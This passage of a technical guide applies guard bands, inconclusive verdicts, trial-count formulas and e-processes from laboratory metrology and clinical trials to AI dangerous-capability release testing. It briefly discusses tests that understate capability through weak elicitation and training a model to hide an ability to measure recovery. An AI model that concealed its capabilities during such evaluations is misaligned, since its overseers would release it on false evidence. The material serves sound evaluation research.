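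The guide covers rules with two outcomes, so each rule has a band on only one side of the limit. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, include a rule with a band on both sides. Each band is one expanded uncertainty wide, which gives four verdicts: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail.

Suppose the laboratory measures mercury with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 ng/L, so that $U$ is 1 ng/L. The edges are then at 9 and 11. For a reading $y$ and a limit $T$, the chance that the true value exceeds the limit is

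$$P(\text{true value}>T)=\Phi\left(\frac{y-T}{u}\right)$$

if the errors follow a normal distribution and the laboratory knew little about the sample beforehand. Accepting the water would be a mistake with this probability.

| Verdict | Readings (ng/L) | Chance that the water exceeds the limit | Example reading | Chance for that reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | below 9 | under 2.5% | 8.6 | 0.3% |
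| Conditional pass | 9 to 10 | up to 50% | 9.4 | 12% |
| Conditional fail | 10 to 11 | 50% or more | 10.4 | 79% |
| Fail | above 11 | over 97.5% | 11.5 | 99.9% |

For the two kinds of fail, ILAC instead gives the risk of wrongly rejecting the item, which is up to 50% for a conditional fail and under 2.5% for a fail.

Conditional passes and conditional fails are both inconclusive under a three-outcome rule, though their names can suggest otherwise. The Irish national metrology laboratory uses the same four verdicts, and NSAI NML's *Decision Rule Policy* says it is "not possible to state compliance" after a conditional pass. A laboratory likewise cannot state non-compliance after a conditional fail. The customer learns which side of the limit the reading fell on, but a conditional pass can be wrong almost half the time. Treating it as a pass would turn the rule back into a simple two-outcome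 comparison.

According to ILAC, a band of $1.5U$ keeps the chance of a false acceptance below 0.16%, and one of $0.83U$ keeps it below 5%. The $0.83U$ band reproduces the rule for 200 trials. At a true rate of 10%, the standard uncertainty is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, so $U$ is 4.2 points and $0.83U$ is 3.5. This puts the edges at 6.5% and 13.5%, which are also the lowest and highest inconclusive rates under the exact method.

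These risks apply to a single item. A laboratory can instead limit the average risk over all the items it tests, which allows much narrower bands if few items are near the limit. ILAC's rule for calibrating instruments limits the average false-acceptance risk to 2%. If the permitted error is four times $U$, the band is only about 3% of the permitted error, compared with 25% for a band of one $U$. But an instrument at the edge of acceptance then has about a 40% chance of being out of tolerance. Limiting the average risk therefore gives little assurance about a model that is known to be close to a threshold.

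### Choosing the band or inheriting it

Trial designers adjust the cut-offs and the sample size together until the chance of an inconclusive result is low enough. A laboratory that uses guard bands controls the risk of a wrong verdict, but not how often the result is inconclusive. Water with exactly 10 ng/L of mercury would get one of the two conditional verdicts about 95% of the time. In Shan's trial, a halfway drug had a 14% chance of an inconclusive result.

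Because the band depends on the instrument, two laboratories can reach different verdicts on the same sample. A laboratory with a $U$ of 0.5 ng/L would pass a reading of 9.4 ng/L, but one with a $U$ of 1 ng/L would not. The World Anti-Doping Agency reduces these differences by fixing a single band for all laboratories, based on the largest uncertainty it accepts.

UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, describes another kind of rule, which sets both the band and a cap on the uncertainty. In its example, the pressure limit is 120 kPa. A reading of 120 or less is a pass and a reading above 130 is a fail, but only if $U$ is at most 2 kPa. All other results lead to a retest. The cap prevents a laboratory from issuing a pass or fail with a poor instrument, much as a minimum number of trials would in a capability test.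 The band would be a bad model for dangerous capabilities because all of it lies above the limit. At a true pressure of 121 kPa and the largest permitted uncertainty, the item would pass about 16% of the time.

Laboratories must agree on the rule with the customer before they measure, whichever method they use. ILAC notes that the same reading can be acceptable with one guard band and unacceptable with a wider one. The international standard for laboratories also requires them to account for uncertainty whenever they state that an item meets a limit, and UKAS calls a decision that ignores uncertainty at every stage "worthless".

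### What does not carry over to AI

Phase II researchers can accept error rates of 10% or 15% because a phase III trial will follow. If a useless drug is wrongly approved for phase III, the larger trial will probably show that it doesn't work before doctors prescribe it widely. The release of an AI model may have no such second check, in which case a false pass does more harm than a wrong approval in phase II. The structure of the trial designs therefore suits AI release tests better than their error limits do.

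For measurement standards, the difficulty is the uncertainty itself. OIML assumes that the item has essentially one true value and the laboratory has corrected for every significant systematic error it has recognised. It also notes that a measuring system often has the same uncertainty for every reading. A laboratory can check such assumptions. In the guide's example of nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter in farm animals, the laboratory adds a known amount to ten blank samples and measures them. The readings have a standard deviation of 0.20 µg/L and show no significant systematic error. The laboratory can use these results to calculate that, with a limit of 2.00 µg/L, a reading of 2.37 µg/L or more is suspect.

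In a capability test, the developer knows only the part of the uncertainty that comes from the number of trials. Suppose the choice of prompts and tools adds a standard uncertainty of three percentage points. The two parts combine as

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+0.03^2}$$

With 200 trials and a band of $2u$, the model would pass only if its observed rate were below about 2.7%, compared with 5.8% if chance were the only source of error. With 2,000 trials the cut-off would rise to about 3.9%, and no number of trials would bring it above 4%. The three-point figure is invented, and developers have no standard way to measure the real one.

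Weak prompting also makes measured success rates too low, whereas a symmetric guard band assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. A laboratory that found such a bias would correct for it. To do the same, a developer would need a model whose success rate under the best possible prompting was already known. The developer could train a model to hide a known ability and measure how much of that ability testers recover. But the next model might respond differently to the same prompts, so the correction might not apply to it.

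Checks on scoring are easier to borrow. In an example for tests of odour, UKAS requires the examiner to show a reliability of at least 99.5% in a daily proficiency test before the laboratory may report a result. A developer could require the same of the people or models that judge whether a dangerous task was completed, by testing them on answers whose correct score is known. These checks matter most when the threshold is low. If the threshold is 1% and the scorer wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, a model that never succeeds will have an observed success rate of about 1%, which is already at the threshold.

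## How wide should the inconclusive band be?

The width of the inconclusive band depends on the two error levels, the number of trials and the threshold. The normal approximation gives

$$W\approx(z_{1-\alpha_P}+z_{1-\alpha_F})\sqrt{\frac{L(1-L)}{n}}$$

where $z_x$ is the normal value defined earlier, 1.645 when $x$ is 95%. With both levels at 5%, a 10% threshold and 200 trials, $W$ is about 7 percentage points, which matches the band from 6.5% to 13.5%. Lowering both levels to 1% widens the band by 41%, and undoing that takes twice as many trials. A lower threshold makes the band narrower in percentage points but wider relative to the threshold. At a threshold of 1%, the developer would need 2,200 trials, 11 times as many, for a band that is equally narrow in proportion.

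### How many trials does a pass take?

To choose the number of trials, the developer names a true rate $p_1$ at which a model ought to pass, and the chance $\pi$ that such a model should have of passing. The normal approximation then gives

$$n\approx\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha_P}\sqrt{L(1-L)}+z_{\pi}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{L-p_1}\right)^2$$

With a 10% threshold, a 5% false-pass level and a 90% chance of passing, a true rate of 5% needs

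$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\times0.3+1.282\times0.218}{0.05}\right)^2\approx239$$

The same formula works for fails, with the false-fail level and a true rate above the threshold.

| True rate | Correct verdict | Trials for a 90% chance of that verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | pass | 71 |
| 5% | pass | 239 |
| 8% | pass | 1,770 |
| 9% | pass | 7,400 |
| 11% | fail | 8,000 |
| 12% | fail | 2,070 |
| 15% | fail | 362 |
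| 20% | fail | 101 |

Exact binomial probabilities also give 239 trials at 5%, with a pass for 16 successes or fewer. They give about 1,760 trials at 8% and 76 at 2%. Because success counts are whole numbers, a slightly longer test can be slightly worse. With 245 trials, for example, the cut-off is still 16, and a model at 5% passes only 89% of the time.

The number of trials needed depends much more on $p_1$ than on the error level. Cutting the false-pass level from 5% to 1% raises the number from 239 to about 380, while moving $p_1$ from 5% to 8% multiplies the 239 by seven.

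Epstein (2026) ran into this problem with a three-outcome rule in *AusClinBench*, which tests AI models on the rules that Australian doctors must follow. Higher scores are better here, so a model passes when its accuracy is shown to be above the 95% limit. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 questions correctly (92.7%). Its 95% interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result was inconclusive. At the same score, about 350 questions would be enough to fail the model. To pass on 137 questions, a model needs at least 136 correct answers, which a model with a true accuracy of 98% would get only 24% of the time.

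### The smallest test that can return a pass

The best possible result for a model is no successes at all. If even that result cannot earn a pass, the test is too small. A model at the threshold fails every trial with probability $(1-L)^n$, so a pass is possible only if

$$(1-L)^n\le\alpha_P,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha_P}{\ln(1-L)}$$

At the 5% level, this gives the 29 trials for a 10% threshold and the 299 for 1% mentioned earlier, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each is roughly three divided by the threshold. These are minimums, and a model well below the threshold can still easily miss a pass. A model with a true rate of 5% would pass the 29-trial test only 23% of the time, and even a model at 1% would pass it 75% of the time.

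Shorter tests can still result in a fail. With ten trials and a 10% threshold, four or more successes are a fail and fewer are inconclusive. With a 1% threshold, one success in five trials is a fail.

Kaur compared eight public safety benchmarks with minimums of this kind. Seven have the 299 prompts needed for a 1% limit, but the largest has 2,100, so none is big enough for 0.1%. With 313 prompts, a model whose true rate is 0.1% would give no harmful answers 73% of the time. (Two of the eight don't measure harmful answers at all, as Kaur notes, so the comparison concerns their size and not their quality.)

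Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning), treat the same problem as a one-sided test of whether the true rate is below a safety threshold. They derive exact tests for a finite number of trials and apply them to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims imply. This finding depends on how one reads those claims, because a test with far too few trials for a limit of 1% may have plenty for 10%.

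Their sequential version uses Wald's test and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Wald's test gave about the same reduction for a model at 5% in the earlier example. The reduction is smaller for models near the threshold, where the band matters most. All these results assume independent trials.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. A developer who publishes a separate "capability absent" claim for each of ten tasks needs this correction, because if the model's rate were at the limit on every task, the chance of at least one false claim could reach 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by ten, which raises the smallest test for a 10% threshold from 29 trials per task to 51. A suite that passes only if every task passes doesn't need the correction, as explained earlier.

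Some limits are too low for any affordable test. Kaur proved a theorem about this in July 2026. It compares an elevated harm rate $p$ with an acceptable rate $rp$, such as half as high, and asks whether a clean result can multiply the odds of elevated risk by a factor of $\tau$ or less. With a budget of at most $N$ trials, it cannot do so if

$$p<p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N(1-r)}$$

With $r$ at one half, 100,000 trials cannot halve the odds for rates below about 1 in 72,000, or reduce them a hundredfold for rates below about 1 in 11,000.

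The theorem assumes a fixed scoring rule, roughly independent trials and a budget that limits the number of trials. A stricter scoring rule, which also counts borderline answers as harmful, can raise the measured rate above the boundary. Skilled red-teamers may also get around the budget's limit. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign draws out harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds no harm, it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

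### Deriving the edges from losses

The 5% error levels used so far are a convention. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow showed how to derive such levels for pattern classifiers that may decline to answer, based on the penalties for making a mistake and for declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and $c$ for declining, the classifier should decline whenever the probability of the first class is between $c$ and $1-c$.

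The Bayesian rule described earlier gave both mistakes the same loss, but in a threshold test they usually differ. Let $q$ be the probability, given the data, that the true rate is at or above the threshold. If a false pass costs $C_P$, a false fail $C_F$ and an inconclusive result $c$, the expected losses are

$$\text{pass: } q\,C_P\qquad \text{fail: } (1-q)\,C_F\qquad \text{inconclusive: } c$$

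As long as there is a band, the developer should pass the model when $q<c/C_P$ and fail it when $1-q<c/C_F$. With losses of 100, 10 and 2, the developer passes the model when $q$ is below 2% and fails it when $q$ is above 80%. The loss from a false fail is fairly small in this example, so failing a model takes much weaker evidence than passing it.

The band shrinks as inconclusive results become more expensive, and it vanishes when the two edges meet:

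$$\frac{c}{C_P}=1-\frac{c}{C_F}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad c=\frac{C_P\,C_F}{C_P+C_F}=\frac{1000}{110}\approx9.1$$

The last column below translates the edges into success counts for 200 trials and a 10% threshold, using the uniform prior.

| Cost of an inconclusive result | Pass if $q$ is below | Fail if $q$ is above | Inconclusive counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 11 to 25 |
| 2 | 2% | 80% | 12 to 23 |
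| 4 | 4% | 60% | 13 to 20 |
| 6 | 6% | 40% | 14 to 18 |
| 9.1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | none |

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that declining to answer must carry a smaller loss than a mistake, or always answering would be better. That condition is not strict enough here. An inconclusive result with a loss of 9.5 is better than either mistake, but the developer should still never return one, because failing the model has a lower expected loss whenever passing it is too risky.

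An inconclusive result may also do more harm in one case than in the other. The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) has an example in which a bank can approve a loan, reject it or send it for review. Approving an applicant who defaults costs 100, and rejecting one who would repay costs 30. A review costs 5 if the applicant would repay and 10 if they would default. The bank should approve when the risk of default is below 5/95, or 5.3%, and reject when it is above 25/35, or 71%. For an AI model, an inconclusive result mainly causes delay if the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, the harm depends on whether the developer may release it in the meantime.

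The calculation also works in reverse, to find the losses that an existing rule implies. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), which tests a model that chooses among options, uses a lopsided rule for many of its checks. The model passes if the whole 95% interval is on the safe side of the limit, but fails if the observed value alone is on the wrong side. With a flat prior, this roughly means that the model passes when the probability that its true value is on the wrong side is below 2.5%, and fails when that probability is above 50%. These cutoffs imply that a false pass is 40 times as bad as an inconclusive result, and a false fail only twice as bad. This may be a sensible choice, but a model exactly at the limit would fail about half the time.

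### Who sets the losses?

The losses express what people care about, separately from the probability $q$, which describes the model. *CATWAY* (2026) makes this separation for robots that can carry out an instruction, ask for clarification or refuse. It takes a confidence estimate from the language model and puts the operator's priorities in a table of losses. In a capability test, testers can estimate $q$, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how many weeks of delay are justified to avoid a given risk to the public.

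Developers have a conflict of interest in deciding how bad a false pass is, because they bear most of the cost of a delay while other people bear most of the harm from a false pass. A developer who rates the harm of a false pass at 20 instead of 100 would move the pass edge from 2% to 10% without changing the test data. People who agree that a false pass is worse than a false fail may still disagree about whether it is five times as bad or a thousand times as bad. A regulator seems better placed to choose the figure, after hearing from the developer what a delay would cost.

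The regulator only has to say how many inconclusive results would be as bad as one false pass, and how many would be as bad as one false fail. Multiplying all three losses by the same number doesn't change how wide the band should be, so nobody has to put a price on a catastrophe.

A large ratio can require fewer extra trials than you might expect. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds between a harm rate of 0.5% and one of 1%. The regulator needs 915 clean trials to favour the lower rate strongly enough for release. With a ratio of 10, 458 would be enough. The number of trials grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of trials.

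Losses may also change during testing. *Decision-theoretic rough sets based on time-dependent loss function* (2015) studies rules whose edges move with the losses. If each month of delay adds a larger loss than the last, the band in the table above would gradually close, and models that were inconclusive in March would fail in June on the same data. Few would pass instead, because the pass edge only rises from 2% to 9.1%.

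Chow's rule minimises the expected loss only if $q$ is accurate, and the binomial calculation behind $q$ accounts only for sampling error.

### Errors that more trials do not shrink

Trials on similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses the standard correction for this. If the tasks come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ trials are worth only

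$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 200 trials are worth about 105, and the band should be about 38% wider. Repeating the same tasks helps only up to a point. If the developer has 20 tasks, $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $20/\rho$, which is 200 in this case, even after a million repeats. The correlation between attempts at the *same* task may well be higher. At 0.5, the ceiling is 40.

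Whether this matters depends on what the threshold refers to. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The second has wider intervals because a different set of questions might have been harder or easier. A threshold for dangerous capabilities nearly always concerns the wider range, since attackers will not limit themselves to the developer's 20 tasks.

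The relative size of the two sources of variation differs from test to test. NIST found that a group of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about logical fallacies. The models answered each table problem more consistently than each fallacy question, but their scores varied more from one table problem to another. Adding new questions would therefore help more on the table test, and repeating questions would help more on the fallacy test.

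Published results do not always show which unit the testers counted. Kaur discusses a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts drew a response judged harmful. The 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% applies to prompts, but users receive responses, and the published figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response.

Grading mistakes shift the observed rate. If the grader gets a fraction $f$ of outcomes wrong in each direction, the expected observed rate is

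$$p(1-f)+(1-p)f$$

In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), about 10% of the rulings by panels of AI judges flipped. If $f$ were also 10%, a model with a true rate of 5% would have an observed rate of about 14%, and a large enough test would almost certainly fail it wrongly. The developer can correct for this if $f$ is known, but a one-point error in $f$ leaves an error of about 1.1 points in the corrected rate, however many trials are run. Neither disagreement between the judges nor the doubt they reported helped to identify the unstable rulings. Rulings flipped 10.5% of the time when the panel disagreed widely and 9.1% when it nearly agreed, and in 1,511 individual rulings no judge reported enough doubt to count as an abstention.

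Wrong answer keys cause similar problems. Epstein took one key in the Australian benchmark from a 2017 review that a newer guideline had replaced, so 19 of 28 models lost a mark for giving the current answer. Correcting the key raised the number of questions needed for a fail from about 205 to about 350. If two more keys were wrong, both for answers marked correct for the leading model, the inconclusive result would become a fail.

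If weak elicitation brings out only half of a model's ability, a true rate of 12% looks like 6%, which passes with 200 trials. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that people may improve a model after release by building better tools around it. It concludes that developers who argue that a model is safe because it lacks a capability need a large margin of safety. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that confidence in such arguments should fall as results approach the threshold.

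Real use may also differ from the test. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so we can learn little about attackers from the comparison. But if a test leaves out a kind of prompt that reliably produces harm, a clean result puts no limit on how often harm will occur in use.

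### An allowance and the floor it sets

The developer can account for these errors by moving the pass and fail thresholds apart. Let $b_P$ be the most by which the test plausibly understates the true rate, and $b_F$ the most by which it plausibly overstates it. The model passes only if the upper bound is below $L-b_P$, and fails only if the lower bound is above $L+b_F$. This allowance can differ between the two sides, unlike the symmetric guard band in the previous section, so it suits weak elicitation better.

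Suppose the developer allows three points for understatement and one for overstatement. The normal approximation gives these bands for a 10% threshold and 5% levels:

| Trials | Band without an allowance | Band with an allowance | Width with an allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.5% to 13.5% | 4.0% to 14.6% | 10.6 points |
| 2,000 | 8.9% to 11.1% | 6.1% to 12.2% | 6.1 points |
| 20,000 | 9.7% to 10.3% | 6.7% to 11.4% | 4.7 points |
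| no limit | 10% only | 7% to 11% | 4 points |

The width can never fall below $b_P+b_F$. At 2,000 trials, sampling error accounts for only about a third of the band, so the developer would gain more from better prompting or grading than from another 18,000 trials. With the allowance, a model whose test results reflect a rate of 5% needs about 1,220 trials for a 90% chance of passing, instead of 239, and a model that tests at 8% will almost never pass a large test.

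Developers can base part of the allowance on evidence. They can have a second team write its own prompts and test the same model, regrade a sample of results by hand, or measure how often their methods reveal a capability in a model known to have it. But these checks cover only methods somebody has tried. The largest remaining error comes from techniques nobody has thought of yet, and no experiment can measure it, so the final figure is a judgement. Leaving out the allowance is also a judgement, because it assumes those errors are zero.

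The width is often a round number. For one check without a confidence interval, *Rigel-Ladon* treats anything within 15% of the limit as inconclusive, which for a 10% threshold would be 8.5% to 11.5%. The paper partly compensates for this arbitrariness by showing how far each limit could move before the verdict would change, and a developer could do the same for an allowance. With 8 successes in 200 trials, for example, the upper bound is 7.1%, so the model would pass with an allowance of two percentage points but be inconclusive with an allowance of three.

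### Choosing a width

The steps below combine these parts, using the running example with losses of 100, 10 and 2.

1. State what the threshold refers to. Here it is a 10% success rate on a whole class of tasks under strong prompting, so the test should use many different tasks.
2. Have the regulator, or another body that does not profit from the release, set the two loss ratios. With a fairly flat prior, they translate roughly into a false-pass level of 2% and a false-fail level of 20%.
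3. Set the allowances from whatever checks exist and publish the reasons. With three points below and one above, the pass test uses a limit of 7% and the fail test one of 11%.
4. Choose the rate at which a model ought to pass, and calculate the number of trials. For a rate of 2%, the formula gives about 200.
5. Work out the exact cut-offs and the chance of each verdict. With 200 independent trials, 6 successes or fewer are a pass and 27 or more a fail. A model that tests at 2% passes 89% of the time, and one that tests at 20% fails over 99% of the time.
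6. If too many acceptable models would be inconclusive, improve the test before running it. A model that tests at 5% would pass only 12% of the time under this rule, and raising that to 90% would take about 1,600 trials.
7. Fix the rule in advance, along with a maximum number of trials. Epstein raised the limit from 90% to 95% after seeing some of the results. The final verdict was inconclusive under either limit, but a later reader has to check that.

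Reporting why a result was inconclusive also helps. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, labels each inconclusive result as either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty. More trials can resolve statistical uncertainty, but an incomplete audit needs the missing evidence.

A band that is too wide delays safe models and wastes testing effort. If almost every result is inconclusive, people will start to ignore the verdicts or push for exceptions. A band that is too narrow lets dangerous models through, and the mistake may go unnoticed until someone misuses one.

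Testers can use the losses to work out which mistake is worse in a given case. In about 67% of tests of a model that tests at 5%, the rule above gives an inconclusive result where the original 200-trial rule gives a pass. Each time, this increases the loss by 2 if the model is safe and reduces it by 98 if better prompting would have shown the model to be above the limit. The wider band is therefore worthwhile if more than 2% of the models that test at 5% are actually above the limit. Where testers have good evidence that their prompting brings out nearly everything a model can do, that share may be lower, which would justify a smaller allowance.

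## Can testing continue after an inconclusive result?

After an inconclusive result, a developer will usually want to run more trials, which is reasonable because the sample may have been too small. But each further test adds another chance of a wrong verdict, and the 5% limits in the 200-trial rule cover only one test.

### How the errors add up

Suppose the true rate is exactly 10% and each test has a 5% chance of a pass and a 5% chance of a fail. (The exact 200-trial rule has 3.2% and 4.3%.) The developer throws away every inconclusive result and starts a fresh test. The chance of a false pass within $r$ rounds is

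$$0.05\,(1+0.9+\dots+0.9^{\,r-1})=\tfrac12\,(1-0.9^{\,r})$$

Another developer keeps the old trials, adds an equal number of new ones each round, and applies the same 5% levels to the total. The normal approximation gives the last column below.

| Rounds | False pass, fresh test each round | False pass, new trials added to the old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 8% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
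| 10 | 33% | 17% |
| no limit | 50% | 50% |

Adding to the old data inflates the error more slowly because successive totals share most of their trials and so tend to give the same result. But the total keeps fluctuating randomly and eventually crosses one of the two cut-offs. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking a p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

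These figures assume that the developer accepts any fail. If the developer also explains away each fail and tests again, a model at the threshold has a 23% chance of passing within five fresh rounds, and it will eventually pass if testing continues.

The same problem arises when software decides whether to release a single answer. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, study systems that write an answer, score it, revise it and score it again. A simple rule releases the answer as soon as its score looks significant at some step. If a task is beyond the system, and step $t$ still has at least a chance $c_t$ of producing a misleading score whatever happened before, they prove that

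$$P(\text{release within } T \text{ steps})\ \ge\ 1-\exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\right)$$

If each step has a 5% chance of a wrong release, ten steps give at least a 39% chance of one. Revision raises this risk more than plain retesting does, because each new answer can benefit from scoring weaknesses that earlier feedback revealed.

### Planning the looks

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance when to check the results, and to divide the 5% false-pass level among those checks. A developer might plan to check after 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 trials, with a 1% false-pass level each time. The chance of at least one false pass is then at most 5%, because it cannot exceed the sum of the five separate chances.

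Under this plan, a model passes with 10 or fewer successes after 200 trials, 26 or fewer after 400, or about 78 or fewer after 1,000. The final cut-off is stricter than the 84 successes a single test of 1,000 trials would allow, but a good model can finish early. A model with a true rate of 5% has a 58% chance of passing after 200 trials and about a 93% chance of passing by 400.

Because each look reuses the data from earlier looks, the 1% levels are slightly too strict, and five equally spaced looks can each use a level of about 1.7%. The levels can also differ. A developer who expects to need all 1,000 trials could use 0.5% at each of the first four looks and 3% at the last. The model would then pass at the last look if its observed rate were no higher than about 8.2%. The fail test needs a separate allowance for error.

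Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, use a budget like this to approve changes to AI agents. They prove that a tester may stop at the first look where the upper bound on harm meets the target, provided the tester recorded the looks and each look's share of the error before testing.

Planned looks still fix the number of trials at each stage. A developer who wants to choose the size of the second stage after seeing the first can analyse the stages separately and combine their p-values, much as Koenig and colleagues proposed for two-stage bioequivalence studies. For the pass test, the p-value is the chance that a model at exactly 10% would score the observed count or lower. Fisher's method multiplies the two p-values. For a model at the threshold, the probability that this product is $c$ or less is at most $c(1-\ln c)$, which equals 5% when $c$ is about 0.0087.

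Suppose the first 200 trials produce 13 successes, one too many for a pass under the original rule. The p-value is 5.7%, so the second stage must have a p-value of at most 0.0087/0.057, or about 15%. This requires 15 successes or fewer in 200 new trials, or 33 or fewer in 400. The developer can choose either size after seeing the first result, and the limit still holds. If the first stage has 10 successes or fewer, its p-value is below 0.0087 and the test passes without a second stage.

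The whole procedure has to be set before testing starts. If a developer would have passed with 12 successes in the first stage, but turns to Fisher's method after seeing 13, there are two ways to pass and the developer must add their error rates.

### Evidence that stays valid at any stopping time

When the number of looks isn't known in advance, a tester can use an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester stops, even if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop.

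Statisticians often explain it as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis, at odds that are fair or worse if the hypothesis is true. Such a gambler is unlikely ever to become rich, and Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, says how unlikely:

$$P\left(E_t\ge\frac1\alpha\ \text{ for some } t\right)\le\alpha$$

To see why, suppose $\alpha$ is 5% and the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars. If the probability of reaching 20 dollars were above 5%, the expected wealth on stopping would be more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 dollar, which the definition rules out.

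For the 10% threshold, the pass test needs evidence against a true rate of 10% or more. The tester can bet on a rate of 5% by comparing how well the two rates explain the results. After $n$ trials with $k$ successes,

$$E_n^{\text{pass}}=\left(\frac{0.05}{0.10}\right)^k\left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{n-k}$$

Each success halves the evidence and each failure raises it by 5.6%. At a true rate of 10%, the expected multiplier per trial is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0556 = 1, and at higher rates it is below 1, so the definition holds. The model passes when the evidence reaches 20.

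A separate e-process handles fails. Here the tester bets on 15% against rates of 10% or less:

$$E_n^{\text{fail}}=\left(\frac{0.15}{0.10}\right)^k\left(\frac{0.85}{0.90}\right)^{n-k}$$

The model fails when this reaches 20. Until one of the two reaches 20, the result is inconclusive, and the developer may run another trial, pause for a month or stop testing.

| Successes so far | Pass if the test reaches | Fail if this count comes by |
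|---|---|---|
| 0 | trial 56 | – |
| 5 | trial 125 | – |
| 10 | trial 194 | trial 28 |
| 20 | trial 332 | trial 109 |
| 30 | trial 471 | trial 190 |

If the true rate is exactly 10% and the developer tests forever, the model has at most a 5% chance of ever passing and at most a 5% chance of ever failing. Repeating fresh tests without limit produced a false pass half the time.

Each e-process resembles one side of Wald's test, but the tester can stop before reaching a boundary. This flexibility somewhat reduces power at any given sample size. At trial 200, the e-processes require 10 successes or fewer for a pass and 32 or more for a fail, compared with 12 and 28 for the fixed rule. But a model with a true rate of 5% passes after about 180 trials on average, while a fixed test needs 239 trials to give it a 90% chance of passing.

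Whether a model passes, and how quickly, depends on the bet. With a bet on 5%, the evidence tends to shrink for any model with a true rate above about 7.2%, and a model at 8% would pass only about 41% of the time even with unlimited trials. With a bet on 8%, that model would eventually pass, though much more slowly. The tester can also split the initial dollar among bets on 2%, 5% and 8%, because an average of e-processes is itself an e-process. A model at 8% would then take roughly 1,700 trials to pass. The tester may change bets as results come in, as long as each bet is placed before its trial.

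A developer who has already used the fixed rule can continue testing and still keep the chance of a false pass within 5%, but will need more trials. The 200-trial pass test used 3.2 of the 5 percentage points allowed, which leaves 1.8. The developer can start a new e-process at trial 201 and pass the model if the evidence reaches 1/0.018, or about 56. After 13 successes in the first 200 trials, a model with a true success rate of 5% would need about 240 more trials on average. If the developer had run the e-process from the beginning, the evidence would already be at 3.0, and about 113 more trials would be enough.

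### Audits and release decisions for AI systems

Zhou and colleagues use paired e-processes to search an AI system for weak spots, which are groups of inputs on which average accuracy falls below a set limit. In their experiments, a group must make up at least 5% of use to count as a weak spot. The tester chooses each test case based on earlier answers and can stop at any time.

The audit tests two claims. The "model's" claim is that no weak spot exists, and strong evidence against it means a fail. The "auditor's" claim is that the search method will settle on a weak spot within a budget of $m$ cases, and strong evidence against it means a pass. The audit is inconclusive if neither claim's e-process reaches 20, the threshold for strong evidence, before the maximum number of cases. The two claims cannot both be true, so each test can run at the full 5% level.

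The search can produce a fail from the first case onwards, but a pass is not possible before case $m$. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can return a pass before then more often than its error rate, because the auditor might still find something. With an accuracy limit of 85%, at least 19 correct answers in a row must follow, whatever the size of the bet.

They set $m$ at 40. In simulations based on 448 graduate-level science questions, with a cap of 250 cases and a limit of 85%, an auditor who knew where the weak spot was could demonstrate it in 15 to 25 cases. This is close to the expected number: if the system gets 60% of such questions right, a well-chosen bet reaches 20 after about 16 cases on average. The researchers also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from medical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall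 but only 58% of the time in its worst category. With a limit of 83% and a cap of 400, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and usually needed fewer cases than auditors with a fixed sampling plan.

A pass here means only that this auditor found nothing. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a real weak spot. These passes did not violate the error guarantee, because the auditor's plan would not have found the weak spot and its claim was therefore false. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing implies general robustness in the limit of a large budget, but only if the auditor is certain to find any weak spot eventually. A developer who picks a weak auditor can therefore earn a statistically valid pass that is weak evidence of safety.

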